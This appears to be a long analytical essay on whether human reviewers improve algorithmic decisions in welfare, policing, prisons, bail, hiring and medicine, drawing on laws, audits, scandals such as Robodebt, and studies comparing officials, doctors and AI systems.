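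Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and prisons, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month.

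The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not be enough to avoid the rules. But the Act also permits many more automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs the person affected and lets them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

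In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that agencies must assess the impact of such systems, train staff and offer appeals, though their chief AI officers can waive any of these requirements. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has avoided the label for several tools by arguing that it does not fully rely on their outputs. One is a network of border towers that detect people and alert agents. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

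Under the GDPR, the British Act and the American memorandum, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules that protect the person affected. An agency that adds a reviewer may have lighter duties even if the reviewer never changes a decision. The AI Act avoids this incentive, but its Article 14 sets no test of whether the oversight catches mistakes.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Officials are supposed to notice and override wrong recommendations, but research finds that people often accept bad recommendations and reject good ones.

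If that is right, a caseworker's review can make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. The vendor can say that the agency makes the decisions, and the agency can say that the caseworker does. The caseworker then takes the blame for a tool she did not choose and may not be able to inspect.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For Australia's home-care tool, the department would have to show, perhaps with a trial, that delegates usually notice when the tool's funding level is wrong, and a minister's promise that delegates would check the results would not be enough.

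The best reply is that some faults appear only after everyone has approved the system. A database can start returning wrong values in the second month, and the caseworker may be the only person who can see that a family's score makes no sense. Trials held beforehand also provide limited evidence, since people may treat an invented case less carefully than a real child's case. And an agency that wants its software approved will be writing the justification for approving it.

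This reply supports keeping reviewers, but it does not justify the laws that Green criticises. A department could keep reviewers to catch unforeseen faults and still have to prove that the reviewers are effective before counting them as a safeguard. Whether such proof is likely to exist depends on what officials do with real systems.

### How often officials disagree

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and chose from fixed answers; the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the third profile lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal against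 the result.

Clerks in Polish job centres could change a profile, but they are usually said to have done so in fewer than 1 case in 100. This was probably not because they trusted the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The government later decided to scrap it.

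In Catalonia, psychologists, social workers and other prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. The full version has 43 items and rates the risk as low, medium or high. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time. A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that the final result matches the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases.

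Agudo and colleagues also note that only 18 per cent of inmates labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. The label can still be useful even though most people who receive it do not reoffend. An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), reports that the full version labelled as high-risk about 28 per cent of the released inmates who later committed a violent offence, and 10 per cent of those who did not. About 7 per cent of those released reoffended violently. Of 1,000 such people, 68 would reoffend violently, 19 of them labelled high-risk, and 932 would not, 93 of them labelled high-risk. So 17 per cent of those with the label would reoffend violently, compared with under 6 per cent of the rest. An official would be right to accept the label as a sign of raised risk, but badly wrong to take it to mean that the inmate will probably reoffend. The 3.2 per cent figure does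 not show how officials interpret the label.

Spain's police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer further abuse. Officers ask her a series of questions, and her protection depends on the resulting score. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. The interior ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use alongside a new protocol in 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced the overhaul after officials faced questions about how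 well the tool worked.

One case behind those questions was that of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. One death cannot show how often officers should have raised a score, but it shows how serious the consequences can be when they leave a wrong score unchanged.

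### A good system or a rubber stamp

Suppose that in each of two towns, the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and officials change 40. In the first town, 35 of the 40 they change are wrong. In the second, officials pick cases more or less at random, so only 2 are. The override rate is 4 per cent in both towns, but officials catch 70 per cent of the errors in the first and 4 per cent in the second.

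A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. De-Arteaga and two co-authors summarise research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a risk score. The research found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

Telling the two towns apart requires checking the cases in which officials agreed with the software. A blind panel that reassessed a random sample of 200 such cases should find about 3 mistakes in the first town and 10 in the second. A faster method is to plant a few recommendations known to be wrong and count how many officials catch, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. A department would have to withdraw any planted case before it affected a real applicant.

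Outcomes alone can mislead, because if the police give a high-risk woman an alarm button and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Prisons have the same problem with inmates they keep inside because of a high score. Dribia Data Research found no routine record of whether people reoffended after each assessment and recommended that the prison service create one. Euronews (2024) reported that Eticas has also said there is no data on how prison staff handle RisCanvi's suggestions.

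Even a complete log of overrides would miss some disagreement, because the staff who use RisCanvi also code the answers that go into it. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner's score is too high could revise how she coded his attitude or drug use instead of overriding the score, and the log would record agreement.

Officials agree with RisCanvi in 97 per cent of cases, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are deferring to it. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the system, finds it about as accurate as human experts, so officials would often be right to agree. But he also finds that it tends to be more lenient than the experts. If officials would be harsher on their own, such frequent agreement suggests that many of them set their own judgement aside.

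### Allegheny's wrong scores

The strongest evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes comes from an accident involving Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. In August 2016 the county began to show a risk score to the workers who answer the hotline and decide which reports to send for investigation. The tool uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be taken into care or to be the subject of another call, and it displays the family's highest result on a scale from 1 to 20. If the estimate for being taken into care reaches 18, the software marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

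For some time, a fault made the live database return zeros for certain facts about a family, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017 and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

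Workers sent 66 per cent of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those the software had marked mandatory by mistake. They did better still when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded.

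The officials did take some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The total share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent, so they had shifted their attention towards higher-risk families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded. The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records directly, which still showed the correct facts. They had time to do this, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The screen showed no reasons for a score. Reasons might have exposed the fault, but a tidy summary might also have led workers to skip the records.

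The study has weaknesses, some of which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. It is retrospective, and the fault was not randomly assigned, so families with missing data may have differed in other ways. This could explain why the displayed score made almost no difference among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, even though the tool's arrival changed which families workers investigated. Workers investigated these families about as often when the score on screen was more than 12 points too low. The recalculated scores could also include facts that came to light after the call, which would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this affected the scores much less than the zeros did.

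The workers may also have noticed less than it seems. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a family that should have scored 17 may well have needed a visit. A worker could override a wrong score without realising it was wrong, as long as she kept weighing the call and the records for herself. Many workers overrode faulty scores case by case, but nothing in the study suggests that any of them discovered the fault and had it corrected.

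Even so, the result counts against the strongest claims about human reviewers. Froude calls it a myth that people can review an AI system's output and act without being influenced by it. Some influence is probably unavoidable, but it left reviewers in Allegheny room for a good deal of independent judgement. Green's demand for evidence also looks more reasonable, since the Allegheny agency could have met it, at least in part.

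### Why officials go along

Whether people see the system's assessment before forming their own view may explain some of the difference between Allegheny and Catalonia. A RisCanvi user receives the assessment and then presses one of two buttons, to confirm or change it, and never has to state her own view. Agudo and colleagues suspected that the assessment works as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

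They tested this online with 150 people in Spain, who judged how likely it was that three defendants were guilty. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, two of them less clearly than the rest. Half of the participants saw a wrong answer from a supposed AI system before they judged the case, and half saw it only afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, the wrong advice reduced accuracy most when participants saw it before judging.

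The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which professionals behaved much like laypeople, but Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), one of whom helped create RisCanvi, found in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* that professionals predicted better overall. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller in a prison, though asking officials to write down their own view first takes little effort.

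Officials also have to think about their jobs. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, blames the low rate of disagreement partly on defensive pressure within the civil service. A simple calculation shows how such pressure works. Suppose an official believes that the system is wrong with probability *w*. If she overrides it and turns out to be mistaken, she suffers a penalty *O*, such as a reprimand. If she goes along with it and it was wrong, she suffers *F*. Overriding is the safer course for her only if *wF* is greater than (1 − *w*)*O*, or

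*w* > *O*/(*O* + *F*).

If the penalties for a mistaken override and a mistaken approval are equal, an official overrides the system when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is nine times as large, she needs to be 90 per cent sure that the system is wrong. She may therefore approve nearly everything without having any automation bias.

An agency might try to correct this by punishing officials who approve a bad recommendation. If it goes too far, officials will change results to protect themselves. A police officer, for example, might raise every woman's score until the high-risk label no longer helps anyone set priorities. Punishment can also be unfair, because an officer who had ten minutes and a score marked "low" is easier to discipline than the people who chose the cut-off. Madeleine Clare Elish has called the person in this position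 a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her description of how the human takes the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

People who receive a wrong decision usually have more reason than any official to get it changed. Two scandals show what can happen when they have no practical way to do so.

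Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual figure held by the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply proof, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

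Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits while correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her $500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits. The averaging involved no machine learning, but the government automated it along with the comparison and much of the work of raising debts, so few officials were in a position to notice that the method made no sense for people with irregular work.

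Recipients could appeal, but first they had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. Some won at a tribunal. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. It conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful only after a 2019 Federal Court test case. In 2020 it agreed to repay about 470,000 debts. A royal commission (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

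People did much of the harm in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, though it is known as a case of an algorithm accusing families of fraud. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model that gave benefit applications a risk score and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no explanation for the scores.

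Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they had used a particular childminding agency. They reclaimed a full year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019. Many parents could not find out what they were accused of, and some who asked for their files received blacked-out pages. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

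Robodebt removed officials from a process that needed them, while the Dutch authority had officials at almost every stage. A reviewer would have done little for the Dutch families if she applied the same strict rule and believed the software had found a fraudster. People in both cases needed someone who would hear their side and had the power to act on it. They also needed the agency to treat a successful appeal as evidence about everyone in the same position. The Australian tribunal could overrule the system by cancelling one person's debt, but this did not correct the system for anyone else.

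### What an official needs in order to disagree

Whether officials have enough time is the easiest condition to check. Spanish officers raised VioGén's score in about 5 per cent of cases, and less often when they felt overworked, according to the audit text in the AI Incident Database. If it takes 20 minutes to read a home-care file and the department allows 10, the delegate can properly examine at most half of her cases. A department that adds software to save money will be tempted to cut this reading time, and a legal definition of meaningful involvement cannot replace it.

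An official also needs information that did not come through the software. In Allegheny, this information came from the phone call and the original records, which were right even when the score was wrong. Someone who sees only the coded answers and the result can check the arithmetic but cannot discover that an applicant was too proud to admit having fallen. The system's explanations are a poor substitute because they draw on the same faulty inputs.

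Officials need the authority to change the result itself, which Australia's home-care delegates lack. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, adds that somebody must also have the power to suspend the system, since otherwise a reviewer who finds the same fault in every file can only keep overriding it. Requiring approval need not stop officials from overruling the system. Allegheny's workers closed 43 per cent of the cases wrongly marked "mandatory", although each one needed a supervisor's consent.

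To avoid penalising dissent, an agency should ask for reasons in the same way whether an official accepts or rejects a recommendation. If only rejections require a written justification, approving is quicker, which gives officials with a heavy caseload a reason to approve. Managers can also discourage overrides by setting a target for agreement, or by treating a high override rate as poor performance before anybody has checked whether the overrides were right.

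Finally, the person affected must be able to start the process herself, so she has to know that a score exists. Only 35 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed about VioGén knew their score, though the sample was not representative. In Catalonia, judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, so an inmate would find it very hard to challenge the RisCanvi result behind a refusal. Agencies should tell people the result and the facts behind it in time to object, and give them access to an official who can change it. For debts and cuts in support, agencies should also wait for that official's answer before taking the money.

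## What human choice costs in welfare

An official with the time, information and authority to overrule a system helps people only if she is right often enough when she does. If the system's decisions are better than hers, her mistaken overrides can leave people sicker, poorer or wrongly jailed. The person harmed is often not the one who made the choice. For example, if a judge trusts his instincts and releases the wrong defendant, a stranger may be robbed.

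### When overrides pay

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions about home care and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Officials override 800 of the 10,000 decisions, correcting 300 errors but introducing 500 new ones. The number of errors rises to 1,000 − 300 + 500 = 1,200.

Each correct override removes one error and each incorrect one adds one, so overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. Here only 37.5 per cent were correct, so applicants would have been better off without the overrides. The officials were still almost four times better than chance at finding errors, because the system errs in 10 per cent of cases and overriding cases at random would have been correct only 10 per cent of the time.

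The same officials do more harm as the system improves. They overrode 30 per cent of its wrong decisions and about 5.6 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, if the system made only 100 errors, they would correct 30 and add 550. If it made 4,000, they would correct 1,200 and add about 330. They correct as many errors as they add when the system errs in roughly 16 per cent of cases. A department that replaces its software therefore can't assume that its reviewers are still useful.

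The rule that overrides must be right more than half the time also assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If wrongly refusing care does three times as much harm as wrongly granting it, and all 800 overrides grant care the system had refused, the 300 correct ones prevent 900 units of harm and the 500 mistaken ones add 500. The officials therefore reduce harm overall even though most of their overrides are mistakes. They need to be right more than a quarter of the time when they grant care, but more than three-quarters of the time when they refuse care the system had granted.

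### Judges who overrule a risk score

When American judges set bail, they decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' choices with an algorithm's predictions. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56 per cent failed to appear in court and 63 per cent were arrested again. Stricter judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but if they had started with the riskiest, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing about half as many extra defendants. Poor selection therefore hurt both the victims of crime and the people jailed for no benefit.

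*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant's likelihood of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention.

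The judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, the judges detained more defendants against its recommendation (roughly 3,800) than they released (roughly 3,300).

A judge may overrule the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a disagreement about values, or because she thinks it has misjudged who is dangerous. To isolate judges' skill at prediction, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of those 80 with the misconduct expected had she released the 80 with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more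 people for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

One objection to this comparison is that the tool would have released some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody can see what those defendants would have done if free. The problem is serious because the share of judges who did worse than the tool is 98 per cent if every jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly, but zero if every one would have offended.

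Angelova and colleagues got around this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records show what happens when people a strict judge would have jailed go free. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, misconduct is 14 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. Extending that trend gives 16 per cent for a judge who releases everyone. The extension is fairly short, since many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, and other methods of extrapolation gave similar results. But a benefits office that allocates cases by district could not use this method, and would find it much harder to tell whether its officials' overrides help.

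The judges may also have been pursuing something that the tool did not measure. A judge might release a mother of three who is slightly riskier than a man with no children, because jailing her would do more damage. The study would count that as bad prediction. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the tool predicts. Comparing misconduct rates cannot settle whether the law should ignore the children. Angelova and colleagues think such comparisons are much harder to make at sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh several aims.

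I would put more weight on how little these judges knew. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. Allegheny's hotline workers had at least heard the call. The study is strong evidence against letting judges overrule a tool after only reading a file, but weaker evidence against letting them do so after half an hour with the defendant and her lawyer.

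Ten per cent of the judges did beat the tool. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence.

The city cannot restrict overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases each. It cannot pick them out by age, politics or experience either, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. It could still teach every judge to look at what the best ones look at.

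### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Private employers have run into the same problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the firms began using the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the firms benefited substantially while leaving the decision to managers.

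The firms would probably have gained more if managers had overruled the ratings less. Among the 445 managers, those whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. Better-rated applicants whom a manager passed over for somebody rated red, then hired in a later month, stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red-rated workers chosen ahead of them. The managers' preferences hurt both the firms and the better-rated applicants, who had to wait for work.

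A long stay is the firm's aim, and a worker who leaves after three months for better pay has lost nothing. The managers might also have been looking for people who worked faster. Hoffman and colleagues checked this in the six firms that recorded output per hour and found no sign that exceptions were more productive. They could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after green ones said no. But the result held when they kept only months with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

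They warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work or in teams, and that tight limits could demoralise good managers. These managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. An official who sets a level of home care and never hears how the applicant got on has much the same problem.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

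Risk scores and hiring tests are simple tools. Evidence on newer systems comes mostly from experiments, many in medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better.

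In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers drew on 420 papers to repeat the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person using AI does about as well as someone at the 70th percentile of people without it.

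The objection depends on the second comparison, which is the less reliable of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. AI agents did most of the reviewing, with small checks by the researchers. A department also has to decide who should handle a task before it knows who is better at it, whereas in the experiments the better performer is identified only afterwards.

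Several medical trials have tested doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone on the same written cases. In the earliest, from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and the usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, though it scored far higher by itself. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and differed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors to diagnose difficult kidney cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment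 Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical-care physicians to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |
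| Sivaraman and colleagues, complex sepsis | 47% | 56% | 32% |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only along each row. In the first three trials the AI had the highest score, although Everett's doctors came close enough that the difference could be chance. (It made no clear difference whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own.)

In the kidney trial, the loss came mainly from doctors trusting the AI too little, the reverse of automation bias. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 93 of them. When the first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer in only 1 of 69 cases.

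Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found something similar when 101 physicians wrote care plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. AI help improved the plans, but leading models scored higher on their own. The physicians had left out many of the AI's good recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's.

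That finding depends on a score for which specialists rated each recommendation only on medical harm to the patient, not on money or the strain on hospitals. An AI system can list every test without bearing the consequences, but the patient has to take time off work for each one, and other people are waiting for the scanner. In a small study of nine primary-care doctors, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that physicians often filtered the AI's suggestions, and cites earlier work in which language models recommended more tests at higher cost. So the doctors Wu and colleagues studied may have been right to ignore some of the advice. This explanation doesn't apply to the kidney trial, where the task was only to diagnose the patient.

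A more general weakness is that all these cases were on paper. Somebody had already noticed the relevant facts and typed them out, so the doctors had no chance to see what the AI could not. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues say that their results cannot justify replacing doctors. Older models also did worse. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies, with systems such as GPT-4, in which expert physicians were 15.8 per cent more accurate than the AI. That result is now out of date, but it shows that the answer depends on which system and which doctors one compares.

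Whether human choice reduces welfare also depends on the patient. In the records of 6,928 people with sepsis, the AI's recommendations were linked to better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases. Sivaraman and colleagues used such cases in their experiment. Doctors who always followed the AI would have chosen well only 32 per cent of the time, while those who saw its single recommended treatment chose well 56 per cent of the time. They often adjusted the bad advice slightly, for example by changing the amount of fluid. A hospital that looked only at the overall average would have automated the decision, and patients with the most complex cases would have been worse off.

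### A fault that reaches everyone

Reviewers who do a little harm in an ordinary year may still be worth keeping as insurance against a rare system fault. The officials in the first example add 200 errors in an ordinary year. If a fault makes the system wrong in 6,000 of its 10,000 cases, and the officials still override 30 per cent of wrong decisions and 5.6 per cent of right ones, they reduce the errors to about 4,400, nearly 1,600 fewer than the system would make alone. They are worth keeping if such a fault occurs more often than about one year in nine.

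This assumes that reviewers spot errors as well in the bad year as in the good ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. A fault that skews every recommendation in the same direction may also skew the reviewers' judgment.

An official could guard against a shared fault with less work by checking 50 of the 10,000 decisions at random. She would find about 5 errors in a normal year and about 30 in the bad year, which would be enough reason to stop the system. Other software can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that their errors only partly overlap. The danger of a shared fault is therefore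 a strong reason to keep people who can halt a system, but not much of a reason to let them change individual decisions.

### Waiting for a person

Even good reviewers can do more harm than they prevent if they are slow. Suppose officials cut the number of errors from 1,000 to 800, and each error does 1,000 units of harm. Their review prevents 200,000 units. But if it makes all 10,000 applicants wait three more weeks, and each week without help does 10 units of harm, the delay does 300,000 units, mostly to people whose original result was correct. The Australian minister made this kind of argument when he estimated that discretion would add five months to waiting times, though his critics dispute the figure.

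Wu and colleagues measured the harm of inaction by asking what would happen if a doctor did nothing in each of their cases, and found a potential for severe harm in 37 per cent. Advice from individual AI models had that potential in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so even the least safe model's advice was safer than no treatment. A patient who waits for a specialist will get treatment eventually, so the comparison exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It may not exaggerate the harm by much for someone who waits months.

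Delay is often avoidable. The department could start each home-care package on the day the system approves it and have an official review it afterwards. Applicants would then get most of the 200,000 gain without waiting. This works when the decision gives people something and the department can adjust it later. An official still needs to review decisions about debts and detention before they take effect, since nobody can undo time spent in jail.

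### Depending on who decides

Officials also disagree with each other. Suppose two of them separately decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and disagree about 300. One of them must be wrong in each of the 300, so they average at least 150 mistakes each. A department can calculate this minimum average error rate of 15 per cent without knowing the right answer to any case. Sivaraman and colleagues found that, in complex sepsis cases, doctors without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient.

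The same official may also decide differently from one month to the next. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and that they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Some defendants were therefore detained because an election was near, and the public gained almost nothing, since misconduct hardly changed. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points to a likely cause. Judges have reason to be harsh because voters hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed one would have behaved.

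A fixed formula avoids this problem, but language models may not. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice. Consistency also has limited value, since a formula that wrongly refuses everybody is perfectly consistent. The calculation above assumes that each case has a right answer, so it does not cover moral disagreements.

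### Choices that only some people can use

A right to object can widen the gap between people who have help and people who don't. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Fifty have a confident relative to help them, and 30 of these appeal. The other 50 have nobody, and only 5 appeal. If every appeal succeeds, 20 errors remain in the first group and 45 in the second. If the money comes from a fixed budget, the successful appeals may also leave less for people who never complained.

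Abolishing appeals would be a poor remedy because it would make the two groups equal by bringing back 35 errors. The department could instead apply the decision in each successful appeal to everyone who gave the same answers, or have an official call a random sample of people who were refused and did not complain.

Lack of money can limit choice as much as lack of confidence. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a defendant with monetary bail typically had to deposit 10 per cent of it to go home. If bail is $5,000, somebody who can't find $500 can't choose to leave. The judges who beat the risk tool relied less on monetary bail and more on conditions such as counselling or addiction treatment, so in this case the fairer use of discretion was also more accurate.

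### Where choice and welfare really conflict

Much of the measured loss comes from how people and systems share the work. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the review can't show that the division caused the improvement. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that the format of the AI's advice also matters, with a large effect on physicians.

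Leaving people more to decide sometimes leads to worse choices. Doctors in the sepsis experiment who saw a single recommendation chose well 56 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw two or three options and 43 per cent for those who saw only what to avoid. Only the gap between the first and last groups was clearly larger than chance would explain. Several doctors found opposing suggestions with similar scores confusing. In the wildfire game, by contrast, people choosing from a short list of well-scored options did better than both people choosing freely and the AI alone. A department would have to test which format suits its own decisions.

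Sometimes there is nothing to redesign. If a system is reliably better at a task than the official, and the official has no information that the system lacks, overrides leave applicants worse off on average. But this is hardly a conflict between applicants' welfare and their freedom, because the official was making the choice. Without overrides, applicants lose only the chance to put their case to a person, which the department could still offer through an appeal.

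Choice and welfare are in real conflict when a woman makes the choice herself and the result is worse by her own standards as well as the department's. Suppose 100 older women can either stay at home or move into residential care, and that 10 would have a serious fall within a year if they all stayed, compared with 4 if they all moved. A clear explanation of the risk, a bathroom rail and an alarm may reduce the six additional falls to three, but some women will still choose to stay, and some of those who fall will wish they had moved. They will suffer most of the harm, though their daughters and the hospital will bear some of it.

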